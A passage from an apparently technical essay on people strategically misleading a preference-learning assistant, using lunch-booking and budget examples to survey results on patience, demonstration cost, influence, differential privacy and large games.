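Assistants can also be short-sighted, to save computation. The rule that Fern and Tadepalli studied looks one step ahead but assumes nothing about how far ahead the person looks. They prove that the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goals, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over goals with probabilities $p$. If one of 1,024 goals has a 90% chance and the others share the remaining 10% equally, the limit is about 1.5 refusals, compared with ten if all the goals are equally likely. They also construct a problem with equally likely goals in which every assistant, however far it plans, averages at least half the base-2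 logarithm of the number of goals, or five refusals for 1,024 goals.

### The cost now and the gain later

Suppose a misleading choice costs a person $C$ now, compared with her best sincere choice. After $D$ steps, the assistant begins to act differently because of it, which is worth $g$ more to her at every step from then on. Misleading the assistant pays if

$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}\, g > C.$$

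A myopic person never gains from it if $D$ is at least 1, because the left side is then zero. Whether anyone else gains depends on the sizes of $g$ and $C$.

Suppose Dana and Eli now share the lunch assistant with Fay. On Monday, each of them buys their own lunch. The assistant counts the purchases as votes, breaks ties at random, and from Tuesday books the winning lunch for all three. Noodles, pizza and tacos are still worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Dana, and she expects Eli to buy tacos and Fay to buy pizza. If Dana buys noodles, there is a three-way tie, which is worth (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.33 a day to her on average. If she buys pizza, pizza wins, which is worth 0.4 a day. Compared with noodles, buying pizza gives her 0.2 less on Monday and an average of 0.067 more each day afterwards.

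If she doesn't discount at all, the false purchase is worth it to her once the assistant books more than three lunches. If the bookings go on for ever, it is worth it when δ is above 0.75. At δ = 0.9 she would buy pizza, but not if the assistant waited until the twelfth day after her purchase to start booking. If Monday's lunch mattered twice as much to her, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.75 to 0.86.

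People who make mistakes become sincere gradually, not at a sharp threshold. Suppose the assistant books only one lunch, so that Dana's best choice is honest, and that she makes Boltzmann mistakes over the total of both lunches with β = 5. Noodles lead pizza by only 0.2 − 0.067 = 0.133 in that total, so she buys noodles 1.9 times as often as pizza. A sincere person with the same β would buy them 2.7 times as often. An assistant that assumes she is sincere will estimate the gap as 0.133 instead of 0.2. If the purchase counts $w$ times as much to her as the later lunch, the error is $0.067/w$, which shrinks as $w$ grows but never reaches zero.

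### Taking turns

In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues use this cost to limit how much people mislead an assistant that lets them choose before it takes over. Each person has $K$ turns, and then the assistant makes one choice for everybody. Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favourite option and $\Delta$ the gap between it and her next best. Their Theorem 7 concerns people who pick a favourite in less than a share $q$ of their turns. If

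$$K > \frac{R^*}{(1-q)\,\Delta},$$

any such strategy is worse than always picking a favourite, whatever the others do.

A person who picks something other than her favourite in more than $(1-q)K$ of her turns loses at least $\Delta$ each time, so she loses more than $(1-q)K\Delta$ overall. The assistant's single choice can't be worth more than $R^*$ to her. For Dana, $R^*/\Delta$ is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so with more than 30 turns she would always lose overall by picking noodles less than 90% of the time.

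When Dana and Eli take turns, each lunch has a total value of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for pizza. After 31 turns each, they have lost 12.4, which is a lot to give up to protect one later decision from dishonesty. If the assistant books more than one lunch afterwards, the possible gain from dishonesty and the number of turns the proof requires both grow in proportion.

The theorem also requires that people don't react to one another's choices, an assumption the paper does not make. Suppose Dana goes first, and Eli chooses pizza as long as she has always chosen it, and tacos otherwise. If she honestly chooses noodles, she gets 0.6 on her own days and nothing on his. If she chooses pizza, she gets 0.4 every day. Over $K$ turns each, she gets $0.8K$ by choosing pizza and $0.6K$ by being honest, so honesty becomes less attractive as the number of turns grows. Fickinger and colleagues let each choice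 depend on everything that has happened so far, so their definition includes people like Eli.

Taking turns can also reveal more than each person's favourite. In another of their procedures, the assistant carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. Dana would rather have good things sooner, so she picks noodles, then pizza, then tacos, which reveals her whole ranking. An option gets 1 point each time someone ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The assistant then draws the final option at random, half the time with probability proportional to the points and half the time with equal probability for every option.

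Drawing by points is equivalent to picking one person at random and then drawing an option from her list, with higher-ranked options more likely, so nobody gains by giving a false ranking. But for Dana and Eli the procedure gives an average total of only 0.66, compared with 0.8 for pizza. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with $M$ options the ratio of the best total to the procedure's average grows no faster than $\sqrt{M \log M}$.

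### How much a demonstration has to matter

The December 2020 follow-up puts the same idea into a general formula. Fickinger and colleagues give a person's own demonstration the weight $w$, so that she chooses her path $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$w\,R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big),$$

where $g$ is again the assistant's procedure. Their Proposition 2 concerns rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ at each step. It claims that if $w > M$, every procedure is straightforward in Gibbard's sense.

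The claim holds, apart from ties, if a demonstration is a single choice. A worse choice loses the person at least 1, which counts for at least $w$, and the assistant's choice can't gain her more than $M$. But a path of $T$ steps can be worth up to $T \times M$. Suppose paths have 40 steps, rewards are 0 or 1 (so $M = 1$), and $w = 2$. A procedure could give a person a path worth 40 if she strays from her best path for one step, and a path worth 0 otherwise. She loses 2 by straying and gains 40, even though $w$ is greater than $M$. For longer paths, the bound is right only if $M$ caps the total for a whole path. If $M$ caps each step, $w$ has to exceed $T \times M$.

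Ties cause a smaller problem, which no value of $w$ removes. Suppose Dana likes noodles and pizza equally and dislikes tacos. If the others vote for pizza and tacos, she will vote for pizza, and if they vote for noodles and tacos, she will vote for noodles. Her best vote depends on theirs, so the procedure isn't straightforward. Still, a large enough $w$ ensures that she always demonstrates one of her favourites.

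Proposition 3 extends the result to rewards that are not whole numbers. The weight must exceed $M/\gamma$, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. For a vote among people with Dana's gap and values, this bound is 0.6/0.2 = 3. In the lunch example with one later booking, a weight of one third is enough to keep her honest. The general bound is nine times as high because it also covers a procedure that gives her her favourite after a false vote and tacos after an honest one. For paths of several steps, γ must be the smallest gap between the totals of whole paths, which can be much smaller than any gap between her best single step and the others.

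The bound is useless if somebody is almost indifferent between two options, since γ is then close to zero. Proposition 4 shows that a modest weight can still help in such cases. Three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's values $a \ge b \ge c$ add up to 1. A person gains by voting for her second choice only when the other two split their votes between her second and last choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice gives her $b$. So if voting has no other consequence, she has a reason to vote falsely in that situation whenever $b > 1/3$. If all combinations of values are equally likely, one third of people have $b > 1/3$.

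If her vote also gives her what she votes for, with weight $w$, she needs

$$(1+w)\,b > w\,a + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

At $w = 1$, this is true of only one ninth of people, which matches Proposition 4. For any weight, the share is $1/(3(1+2w))$, so at $w = 10$ it is one in 63. The people who remain would mostly be voting falsely for something they like almost as much as their favourite. They would also do so only when the other two people's votes split in the required way, which happens 2/9 of the time if those two vote at random. Even a person who knew the other votes in advance would therefore vote falsely in only about 7% of cases at $w = 0$ and 2.5% at $w = 1$.

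For the same vote, Theorem 8 of the July paper gives a conflicting figure of 1/9 for the share of preferences that are open to manipulation when people announce a choice but not when they demonstrate one. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that stays open to manipulation when people demonstrate a choice. The July wording therefore appears to be a slip, and the December figures are the ones to use.

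Fickinger and colleagues also varied $w$ on the small grid where a simulated demonstrator had misled the assistant. When $w$ was above 100, she did best by being honest, and total welfare rose significantly. This threshold doesn't mean that her own path has to matter 100 times as much to her as the assistant's, because the optimisation program replaces her reward from the assistant's path with a squared distance. This is the distance between the feature totals she demonstrates and the totals that would pull the assistant all the way to her wishes. If she is 20 steps short on one feature, one more step reduces the squared distance from 400 to 361, a gain of 39. A path twice as long would about double the reward at stake but quadruple the squared distance, so the threshold would roughly double. The experiment supports the claim that a higher $w$ favours honesty, but the threshold of 100 doesn't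 carry over to other settings.

### Patient people

Economists and computer scientists have studied patient strategic people mostly in markets. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider a seller who offers the same buyer an item, such as advertising space, at every round and sets the price based on what she accepted before. A truthful buyer accepts any price below her value. A patient one may refuse good prices at first so that the seller lowers them. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to her and the price is 0.6, but one refusal would lower it permanently to 0.3. Refusing costs her 0.2 now and saves her 0.3 at every later round, so it pays if δ is above 0.4.

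The seller can defend himself by reacting only slightly to each refusal. In one algorithm, the price starts at 1 and falls by a small fixed percentage with each refusal, and the best percentage for 10,000 rounds is about 1%. One refusal then gains the buyer little, so unless she is very patient, she soon starts to accept. The proof gives a price by which she is certain to have started accepting.

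In a second algorithm, the seller tests every price for a while and then keeps the one that earned the most. Once he has settled on a price, the buyer's decisions don't affect her future prices, so she has no reason to lie. With more testing, she loses more by lying, as she does with more turns in Theorem 7, but the seller has less time to use what he has learned.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use delay instead. A Stackelberg game is one in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. If the learner ignores everything from the last $D$ rounds, nothing a person does now can affect her for $D$ rounds. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all that follows is worth at most $\delta^D/(1-\delta)$ to her now, so she will never sacrifice more than that. To limit her sacrifices to ε, the learner can wait

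$$D = \left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

rounds. She may still make any misleading choice that costs less than ε, so the learner needs a method that tolerates small errors.

The table shows how quickly both defences weaken as people become more patient. The price column assumes 10,000 rounds and a buyer's value of 0.8.

| δ per round | Price at which the buyer is certain to accept | Delay that limits sacrifices to 0.05 |
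|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 53 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 761 rounds |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 9,904 rounds |

With one interaction a day, the last delay is 27 years. Yet a person with a daily discount factor of 0.999 values a reward a year away at 69% of the same reward today, which is not extreme patience. Delay is more promising when people expect to leave soon. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that δ can also stand for the chance that a person will still be taking part in the next round, so someone with a 10% chance of leaving each day behaves as if δ were at most 0.9.

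Delay also slows learning. The simplest delayed method runs $D$ copies of the learning method side by side, which can multiply the losses by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce these losses by collecting responses in batches. For repeated pricing, their method keeps the seller's loss over $T$ rounds on the order of $\sqrt{T} + 1/(1-\delta)$. The falling-price algorithm of Amin and colleagues guarantees only $\sqrt{T}/(1-\delta)$. At 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.99, these bounds are 200 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

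No pricing method works against every buyer who doesn't discount future rounds. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any method, some buyer makes the seller lose at least one twelfth of the buyer's effective horizon, which is the sum of the weights $1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots$ over all the rounds. Without discounting, this sum is the number of rounds, so the seller's average loss per round stays at least one twelfth however long she learns. But the seller and buyer are in conflict over every cent, whereas an assistant that maximises a group's total reward wants part of what each person wants, so this bound doesn't directly apply to it.

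Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) raise a different objection to delay in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. They argue that users consider how a platform uses their data without much regard for when the consequences will come, and therefore model people who care only about their long-run payoff. They conclude that delay is unlikely to solve the problem, although it would if people discounted the future. Making a misleading choice more burdensome for as long as people keep making it does not rely on people being impatient.

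### A purchase, a work habit and a thumbs-up

A person who misleads an assistant through her purchases usually loses something by it. If she buys the wrong lunch, she has to eat it, and if she refuses a good price, she goes without. She loses less if she can return the item, and if she buys often from a seller who tracks her, she has a motive to refuse good prices. An assistant that adds up several people's wishes also has to put them on a common scale. Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is hard to convert into utility when people have unequal wealth, because giving up ten dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

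A work habit can be more reliable, since the person repeats it and lives with the results. If Ana lays out her monthly reports in the way that suits her, changing the layout to influence an assistant would inconvenience her every month. Habits that she formed before anyone planned an assistant are the safest evidence, because she could not have meant to mislead it. She has more reason to mislead it once she expects it to take over. If she writes reports for one more year and the assistant then writes them for ten, her own year has a weight $w$ of only 0.1. Colleagues who see her work may further discourage a false demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the pranksters would not have corrupted the chatbot Tay if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences.

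A thumbs-up takes almost no effort, so $w$ is close to zero and even a small expected gain can justify a false one. People can also withhold positive feedback. Cen and colleagues describe how a Facebook user may not click on a post that interests her because she expects the platform to show her too many like it. If the platform measures how long she looks at each post instead, she may learn to scroll faster. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) models the same trade-off, in which a user accepts worse choices now to get better recommendations later.

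A learning method can also reduce the gain from false ratings instead of making them harder to give. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method ε-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than ε by answering according to false preferences. If the effort of inventing and keeping up false preferences outweighs a gain of ε for a rater, she does best to rate honestly, even though clicking itself takes no effort.

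A little extra effort can also help people make their preferences understood. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide deliberately whether to open an item but stay on it by impulse, while an algorithm tries to maximise the time they spend. Suppose a user prefers calm music but spends 4 minutes on it and 10 on a distracting singer. She has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before offering him yields less listening time on average than offering calm music, and she gives up a little enjoyment with each refusal. A short-sighted user doesn't refuse, so the algorithm keeps offering him. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they look far enough ahead, and that a signal requiring slight effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look.

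Short-sightedness therefore makes people's choices easier to model, but the assistant still has to interpret them correctly. Time spent is the wrong measure here, even if the user is honest.

An extra click also works differently from a lunch when people disagree. Dana loses 0.2 if she buys pizza to mislead the assistant, because she really prefers noodles, while someone who prefers pizza loses nothing by buying it. The click takes the same effort whether the complaint is true or false. It can show how much a person stands to gain from changing the assistant's behaviour, but Dana could use it to complain about pizza as easily as about tacos.

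## Many people with little influence each

Even a patient person who loses nothing by misleading the assistant may gain little from it if she shares the assistant with thousands of others, because her actions alone change little. Economists use the same argument to justify assuming that shoppers treat prices as fixed. The argument would let a designer treat people as sincere without asking how far ahead they look or what they lose by making a false choice. But it depends on how the assistant combines what people tell it, and on whether people act alone.

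### Influence and the gain it allows

A person's influence at step $t$, written $\lambda_t$, is the most she can change the assistant's action probabilities at that step by switching from one behaviour to another while everyone else keeps to the same policy. The change is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the assistant picks one of 1,000 people at random each day and books that person's favourite lunch for everybody, each person's influence is 1/1,000. If Dana, Eli and Fay vote on lunch, with Eli for tacos and Fay for pizza, Dana can decide which wins, so her influence is 1.

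Let $P$ be the assistant's action probabilities at some step when she follows the assumed policy, and $Q$ the probabilities when she leaves it. Her reward $u(a)$ from the assistant's action lies between $L$ and $L + \rho$. Since $P$ and $Q$ both add up to 1, subtracting $L$ from every reward changes nothing, and so

$$\sum_a \big(Q(a)-P(a)\big)\,u(a) = \sum_a \big(Q(a)-P(a)\big)\big(u(a)-L\big) \le \rho \sum_{a:\,Q(a)>P(a)} \big(Q(a)-P(a)\big) \le \lambda_t\,\rho.$$

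The last sum is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Discounting and adding up the steps gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sum_{t \ge 0} \delta^t\,\lambda_t\,\rho,$$

which is $\lambda\rho/(1-\delta)$ if her influence is always λ. With an influence of 1/1,000, lunches worth between 0 and 0.6, and δ = 0.99, she can't gain more than 0.06 in total. A false purchase that costs Dana 0.2 is then never worthwhile. At δ = 0.999 the limit is 0.6, and the bound no longer rules it out.

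The bound covers only what she gains through the assistant. It leaves out what someone who follows the Boltzmann model could gain by making fewer mistakes, which she could do without an assistant. The bound also assumes that her reward at each step depends only on the assistant's action at that step. If earlier actions also matter, as when the assistant builds something over many days, $\lambda_t$ has to measure the change in the whole sequence of actions up to $t$. A person who can shift each action by $\lambda$ can shift a sequence of $t+1$ actions by up to $(t+1)\lambda$, so the bound becomes $\lambda\rho/(1-\delta)^2$. In the example, it rises from 0.06 to 6.

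Total variation is also a poor measure when the assistant chooses an amount. If one report moves a budget from exactly 50 to 50.01, the distance is 1, although hardly anyone would notice the change. A better measure for amounts is how far one person can move them. The learner that Fickinger and colleagues manipulated matches the average of all demonstrations. If 999 others average 25 steps on grass, someone who wants the average to be 30 would have to demonstrate 5,025, but the path has only 40. Demonstrating 40 instead of her honest 30 raises the average by 0.01.

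### Limiting influence through privacy

A designer can also build small influence into the assistant. Differential privacy is a standard for computations on personal data, meant to keep the result from revealing much about any one person. A randomised procedure $M$ is ε-differentially private if, whenever one person's input changes from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, every event $S$ satisfies

$$\Pr[M(x_i, x_{-i}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x_i', x_{-i}) \in S].$$

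McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), pointed out that people who have limited effect on an outcome also have limited reason to lie about their preferences. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the short proof. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 1, the definition gives

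$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] - \varepsilon,$$

so nobody gains more than ε by lying, whatever the others report.

Differential privacy also limits each person's influence to ε, because changing one person's input can change the probability of any event by at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is never more than ε. Limited influence doesn't guarantee differential privacy, however. If an assistant picks one of 1,000 people at random and books their favourite lunch, each person has an influence of 1/1,000. But one person can raise the chance of a lunch that nobody else wants from 0 to 1/1,000, which no finite ε allows.

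McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, a method for choosing privately, gives each option $o$ a score $q(o)$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon q(o)/(2\Delta)}$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change any score. If the score is the total of people's stated values, each between 0 and 1, then $\Delta$ is 1, and this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = \varepsilon/2$. Here the assistant is the one choosing noisily. With $M$ options, the chosen total falls short of the best by more than $(2/\varepsilon)(\ln M + t)$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$. For three lunch options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shortfall is below 82 at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 people, that is less than 0.01 per person. With ten people, the bound guarantees nothing, because their total can't exceed 10.

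Roth objects that if no report makes much difference to the person who gives it, telling the truth is nearly optimal for her, but so is any other report. He proposes choosing the shared part of the outcome privately, then letting each person's report decide something for her alone. For example, a software seller can use the exponential mechanism to set one price, then sell to every bidder who stated a value above it. A bidder who understated her value may then miss a purchase she wanted, and one who overstated it may pay more than the software is worth to her. Similarly, an assistant could choose a restaurant privately for the whole group, then order for each person according to her stated tastes.

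Another remedy is to punish false reports occasionally. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) gives a procedure that is strategy-proof if each person's reward depends only on her own preferences. With $n$ people, it loses only on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ compared with the best outcome. It requires an objective that no single person can change much. In *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012) describe this approach as combining a private procedure with one that punishes false reports.

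The lunch assistant could penalise lying by ordering for each person separately, from their own stated values, on a few randomly chosen days. If ε is 0.01, Dana gains at most 0.006 on a shared day by lying, and naming a false favourite loses her at least 0.2 on a separate one, so ordering separately on 3% of days is enough to deter her from naming one. She could still say that pizza is worth 0 to her without being penalised, because noodles would remain her stated favourite. To deter that lie too, the assistant would sometimes have to use her stated values to choose for her between pizza and a gamble on noodles or tacos.

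### Many small exaggerations

Small influence limits what one person gains by lying, but many small lies in the same direction can still add up to a large error. In the travel-budget example, a strategic person exaggerated by $(\theta - m)/(nc)$, where $m$ is the budget, $n$ the number of people, and $c$ sets the penalty for a false figure. If a share $p$ of the group is strategic, with an average wish of $\theta_S$, and the whole group's average wish is $\bar\theta$, the budget is

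$$m = \frac{\bar\theta + k\,\theta_S}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{p}{nc}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $\theta_S = 80$, $\bar\theta = 50$ and $c = 0.1$, the budget is 56.9 for ten people and 50.09 for 1,000. In the larger group, a strategic person who wants 80 reports 80.3, which improves her result by only about 0.009, and a designer who assumes people report sincerely makes almost no error.

The result changes if false reports are easier to make or if people coordinate. The table shows the budget when the average wish is 50 and 30% of the group are strategic people who want 80.

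| People | Acting alone, $c = 0.1$ | Acting alone, $c = 0.001$ | Free reports between 0 and 100 | Acting as one group, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.9 | 79.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 56.0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 50.1 | 56.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 |
| 10,000 | 50.01 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 |

In the formula, $n$ and $c$ appear only as a product, so if the penalty is 100 times smaller, the group must be 100 times as large for the same accuracy. To keep the error below 1 in this example, the group needs about $8.7/c$ people. That is 87 people if $c$ is 0.1 and 8,700 if it is 0.001.

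When $c$ is zero, no group is large enough to make the effect of strategic reporting negligible. If the form accepts only figures from 0 to 100, the strategic people all report 100. In a group of 1,000, each of them moves the budget by 0.02, and the 300 of them together move it by 6. In a group of 10,000, each has a tenth of the effect, but there are ten times as many of them, so together they still move it by 6. If the form has no limit on the figures, the budget approaches 80 as $c$ approaches zero, for any fixed number of people.

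Many people probably wouldn't bother to exaggerate for a change of 0.02 in the budget, but that depends on habit and effort, which the model doesn't include. A designer who counts on this is relying on people's indifference or honesty, and the group's size is no reason to expect either.

### People who act together

A group that agrees on its reports has much more influence than its members do separately. If all the strategic people raise their reports by 1, the budget rises by $p$, whereas one person doing this alone raises it by $1/n$. The group's best exaggeration is therefore $p(\theta - m)/c$, and $k$ becomes $p^2/c$, which doesn't depend on $n$. In the example, $k$ is 0.9, the budget is 64.2, and members who want 80 report about 127. An assistant that assumes sincerity will conclude that 30% of its users want a bigger budget than anyone really wants.

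More generally, if the strategic people form $g$ separate groups of equal size, $k$ is $p^2/(gc)$. With ten teams that each agree on their own reports, $k$ is 0.09 and the budget is 52.5, whether there are 1,000 people in all or a million. The assistant's protection depends on the number of independent decisions, which a designer who counts users may greatly overestimate.

Such groups are hard to hold together because each member does better by letting the others exaggerate. In a group of 1,000 people, a member who reports 127 incurs a penalty of about 225. If she secretly reports 80 instead, she avoids the penalty, and the budget falls by only 0.05, which adds about 1.5 to her loss. The group therefore needs some way to notice members who drop out.

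Green shows in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that in a market with many firms, no single firm is visible enough to sustain a strategic equilibrium of this kind unless the firms have extremely precise information. An assistant that publishes each person's report would supply such information. One person with hundreds of accounts doesn't need it, because she has nobody else to deter from deviating. People who let the same program write their reports don't need it either.

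Differential privacy protects only against small groups. Roth notes that if $k$ people change their reports together, the probability of an event can change by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For large markets of $n$ people, he suggests setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A group of $\sqrt{n}$ people, such as 32 out of 1,000 or 100 out of 10,000, can then change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. For 300 people out of 1,000, the limit is a factor of over 13,000, which is too high to give useful protection.

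### Votes and ties

In a vote between two options, one person's vote changes the result only if the others are tied. The chance of a tie depends on what she knows about them. Suppose 10,000 other people vote independently. If each is equally likely to choose either option, they tie about 0.8% of the time. If each has a 55% chance of choosing the first option, the chance of a tie is about $10^{-24}$. If she has no idea which way the group leans, and thinks every possible count equally likely, the chance is 1 in 10,001.

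These are averages over what the others might do, but influence as defined above is the worst case. A voter who knew that the others were tied would have an influence of 1 in a group of any size. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* uses the average, defining a person's influence as how much her action changes the probability of an outcome. It shows that simple majority rule makes influence as large as possible, and that the number of people whose influence exceeds a given threshold is limited, however large the group. For example, if everyone votes as if tossing a coin, only about 250 people can each have an influence above 5%. So in a very large group, almost everyone's average influence is small under any procedure.

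Even so, voters may have a clear reason to vote insincerely. Suppose the lunch assistant holds a daily vote among 1,000 people. About 40% vote for pizza, 40% for tacos and 20% for noodles. Dana likes noodles best, but the chance that her vote could help noodles win is less than 1 in $10^{20}$. The chance that the other voters are exactly tied between pizza and tacos is about 1.4%, and she much prefers pizza to tacos. A vote for pizza is worth only about 0.006 a day to her, but a vote for noodles is worth almost nothing. If voting takes no effort and she cares at all about the result, she votes for pizza, and so does everyone else who likes noodles best.

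The assistant then believes that nobody's favourite lunch is noodles. This may not harm the vote itself, since pizza is a reasonable compromise, but it will do harm if the assistant uses the same belief to order lunch for individuals. If Dana had to eat the lunch she voted for, she would lose 0.2 by voting falsely, and she would gain overall only if the assistant then booked more than 35 lunches because of her vote. With three voters, she needed more than three lunches to gain.

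Jumps of this kind can occur even when people hardly affect one another. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) calls a game λ-large if one player's choice of action changes any other player's payoff by at most λ. Kearns and colleagues describe a large game in which one person can still have a decisive effect on a recommendation. Everyone chooses between the beach and the mountains, and likes company in either place. If $b$ is the share of people at the beach, a beach lover gets $10b$ there and $5(1-b)$ in the mountains, and a mountain lover gets $5b$ at the beach and $10(1-b)$ in the mountains. Everyone going to the beach is a stable outcome, and so is everyone going to the mountains.

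Suppose a system asks people what they like and sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half of those who answer are beach lovers, and otherwise to the mountains. The rule is perverse, but under any rule with a threshold, one person's answer can change where everyone goes. Suppose there are 50 beach lovers and 51 mountain lovers. If they all answer, they go to the beach, and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover doesn't answer, exactly half of those who do are beach lovers, so everyone goes to the mountains and she gets 10. Yet where she herself goes changes any other person's payoff by at most about 0.1.

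Kearns and colleagues remove the jump with a variant of differential privacy. A person's report may strongly affect her own advice, but it must hardly affect the advice everyone else gets. They prove that if the advice is also close to an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains much by ignoring it when the others follow it, everyone does nearly as well as possible by joining the system and following its advice.

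If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each person affects the others by at most $1/n$, the possible gain from doing otherwise shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many people. The proof also assumes that people can stay out but can't lie about their preferences, so it doesn't cover Ana overstating her taste for paperclips.

### What economists have proved about large groups

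The oldest results concern markets. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, ask how much a consumer can gain by misstating her demand to move prices. She can generally gain something, but the gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy grows by adding equal numbers of copies of each consumer, or that it approaches an economy where the equilibrium price responds continuously to demand. If neither condition holds, the price might jump when one person's demand changes, as the holiday advice did.

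*On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* adds that influence also depends on who has private information. If only a few producers have it, each can affect prices through what her behaviour reveals. If prices reveal everything, these producers have a reason to hide what they know. Replicating the economy reduces this effect. Similarly, an assistant that serves 1,000 colleagues may rely on just two of them to know what flights cost, which gives those two more influence.

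Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish gave a general definition that covers auctions and school assignment as well as markets. They call a procedure strategy-proof in the large if, as the group grows, honesty becomes nearly optimal for a person who knows the probabilities of the others' reports but not the reports themselves. The definition assumes that the others report independently and that every possible report has some chance of occurring. Kearns and colleagues, citing an early version, call this the most general result of its kind and note that it relies on a smoothness assumption.

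An auction of many identical items passes the test if every winner pays the highest losing bid, because one bidder rarely sets that price. It fails if winners pay their own bids, since a bidder then saves money by bidding less than her value, however many rivals she has. An assistant would also fail if it divided a million dollars among 1,000 colleagues in proportion to what they claim to need. Suppose everyone needs \$1,000. If one of them claims \$2,000, she receives \$1,998 and each of the others loses about a dollar. She has little influence on the group but nearly doubles her own share, and the gain bound depends on both effects.

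A plurality vote easily passes the test, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. But if voting takes no effort, the noodle lovers still vote for pizza. The definition limits how much people can gain by lying, so it is a good guide to behaviour only if telling the truth has some advantage of its own, or if people are honest when little is at stake.

Kalai's results concern another part of the shortcut, whether people's behaviour is fixed. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai 2004) studies games with many players who care only about how many others of each type take each action. Kalai shows that an equilibrium of the game in which everyone moves at once survives if players move in turn, see some of what others did, revise their choices, make commitments or talk beforehand. His short survey, *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, adds delegation to the list. He requires that players' types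 be statistically independent and that payoffs change continuously with what the group does.

*Large Games* (Kalai and Gradwohl, 2021) gives the example of people deciding whether to isolate during a pandemic. Suppose going out is attractive only if fewer than half of the others do, and everyone decides by tossing a coin. In a group of ten, 70% or more make the same choice about a third of the time, and some people then wish they had chosen differently. In a group of 1,000, so uneven a split practically never happens. The crowd is so predictable that watching it gives people no reason to change their minds. The assistant's policy for one person therefore need not depend on what each of the others has done.

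But a stable policy can be insincere. The strategic people who report 100 whenever they want a larger budget are also in equilibrium, and they will keep reporting 100 even if they see the others' figures. A designer could still treat them as following a fixed policy, but it would have to be this policy of exaggerating, and the assumption would hold only while the assistant averages the reports.

A similar caution applies to oblivious equilibrium, which Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2008 for industries with many firms. Each firm bases its decisions only on its own situation and the industry's long-run average, and ignores what its rivals are currently doing. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy prove that this comes close to a full equilibrium as the market grows, as long as no firm is likely to become dominant. A person who responds only to her own wishes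 and the assistant's usual behaviour makes the same simplification. Her policy is easy to write down, but a designer who changes the assistant's plan has to work out her policy again.

All these results require many people to affect the same decision. If an assistant has a million users but books each lunch for three of them, Dana has as much influence on her own lunch as she would if her group of three were the assistant's only users.

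## People who do not know that the assistant learns from them

When three people share the lunch assistant, what Dana buys on Monday can determine what it books from Tuesday on. She can take advantage of this only if she knows about it. If nobody has told her that the assistant counts Monday's purchases, she buys noodles because she likes them best, even though buying pizza would have served her better in the long run. The assistant can then infer from her purchase that she likes noodles best.

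### Unaware, mistaken and informed people

A person is unaware if she doesn't know that anything learns from what she does. She is mistaken if she knows that something learns from her but is wrong about how her behaviour affects the result. She is informed if she knows the rule. The strategic people in the earlier examples were all informed.

The earlier limit on what a person can gain by misleading the assistant depended on her actual influence, but she decides what to do based on the influence she believes she has. An unaware person believes she has none, so she expects to gain nothing and acts sincerely, even if she is very patient and her choice decides everything. She also doesn't try to teach the assistant.

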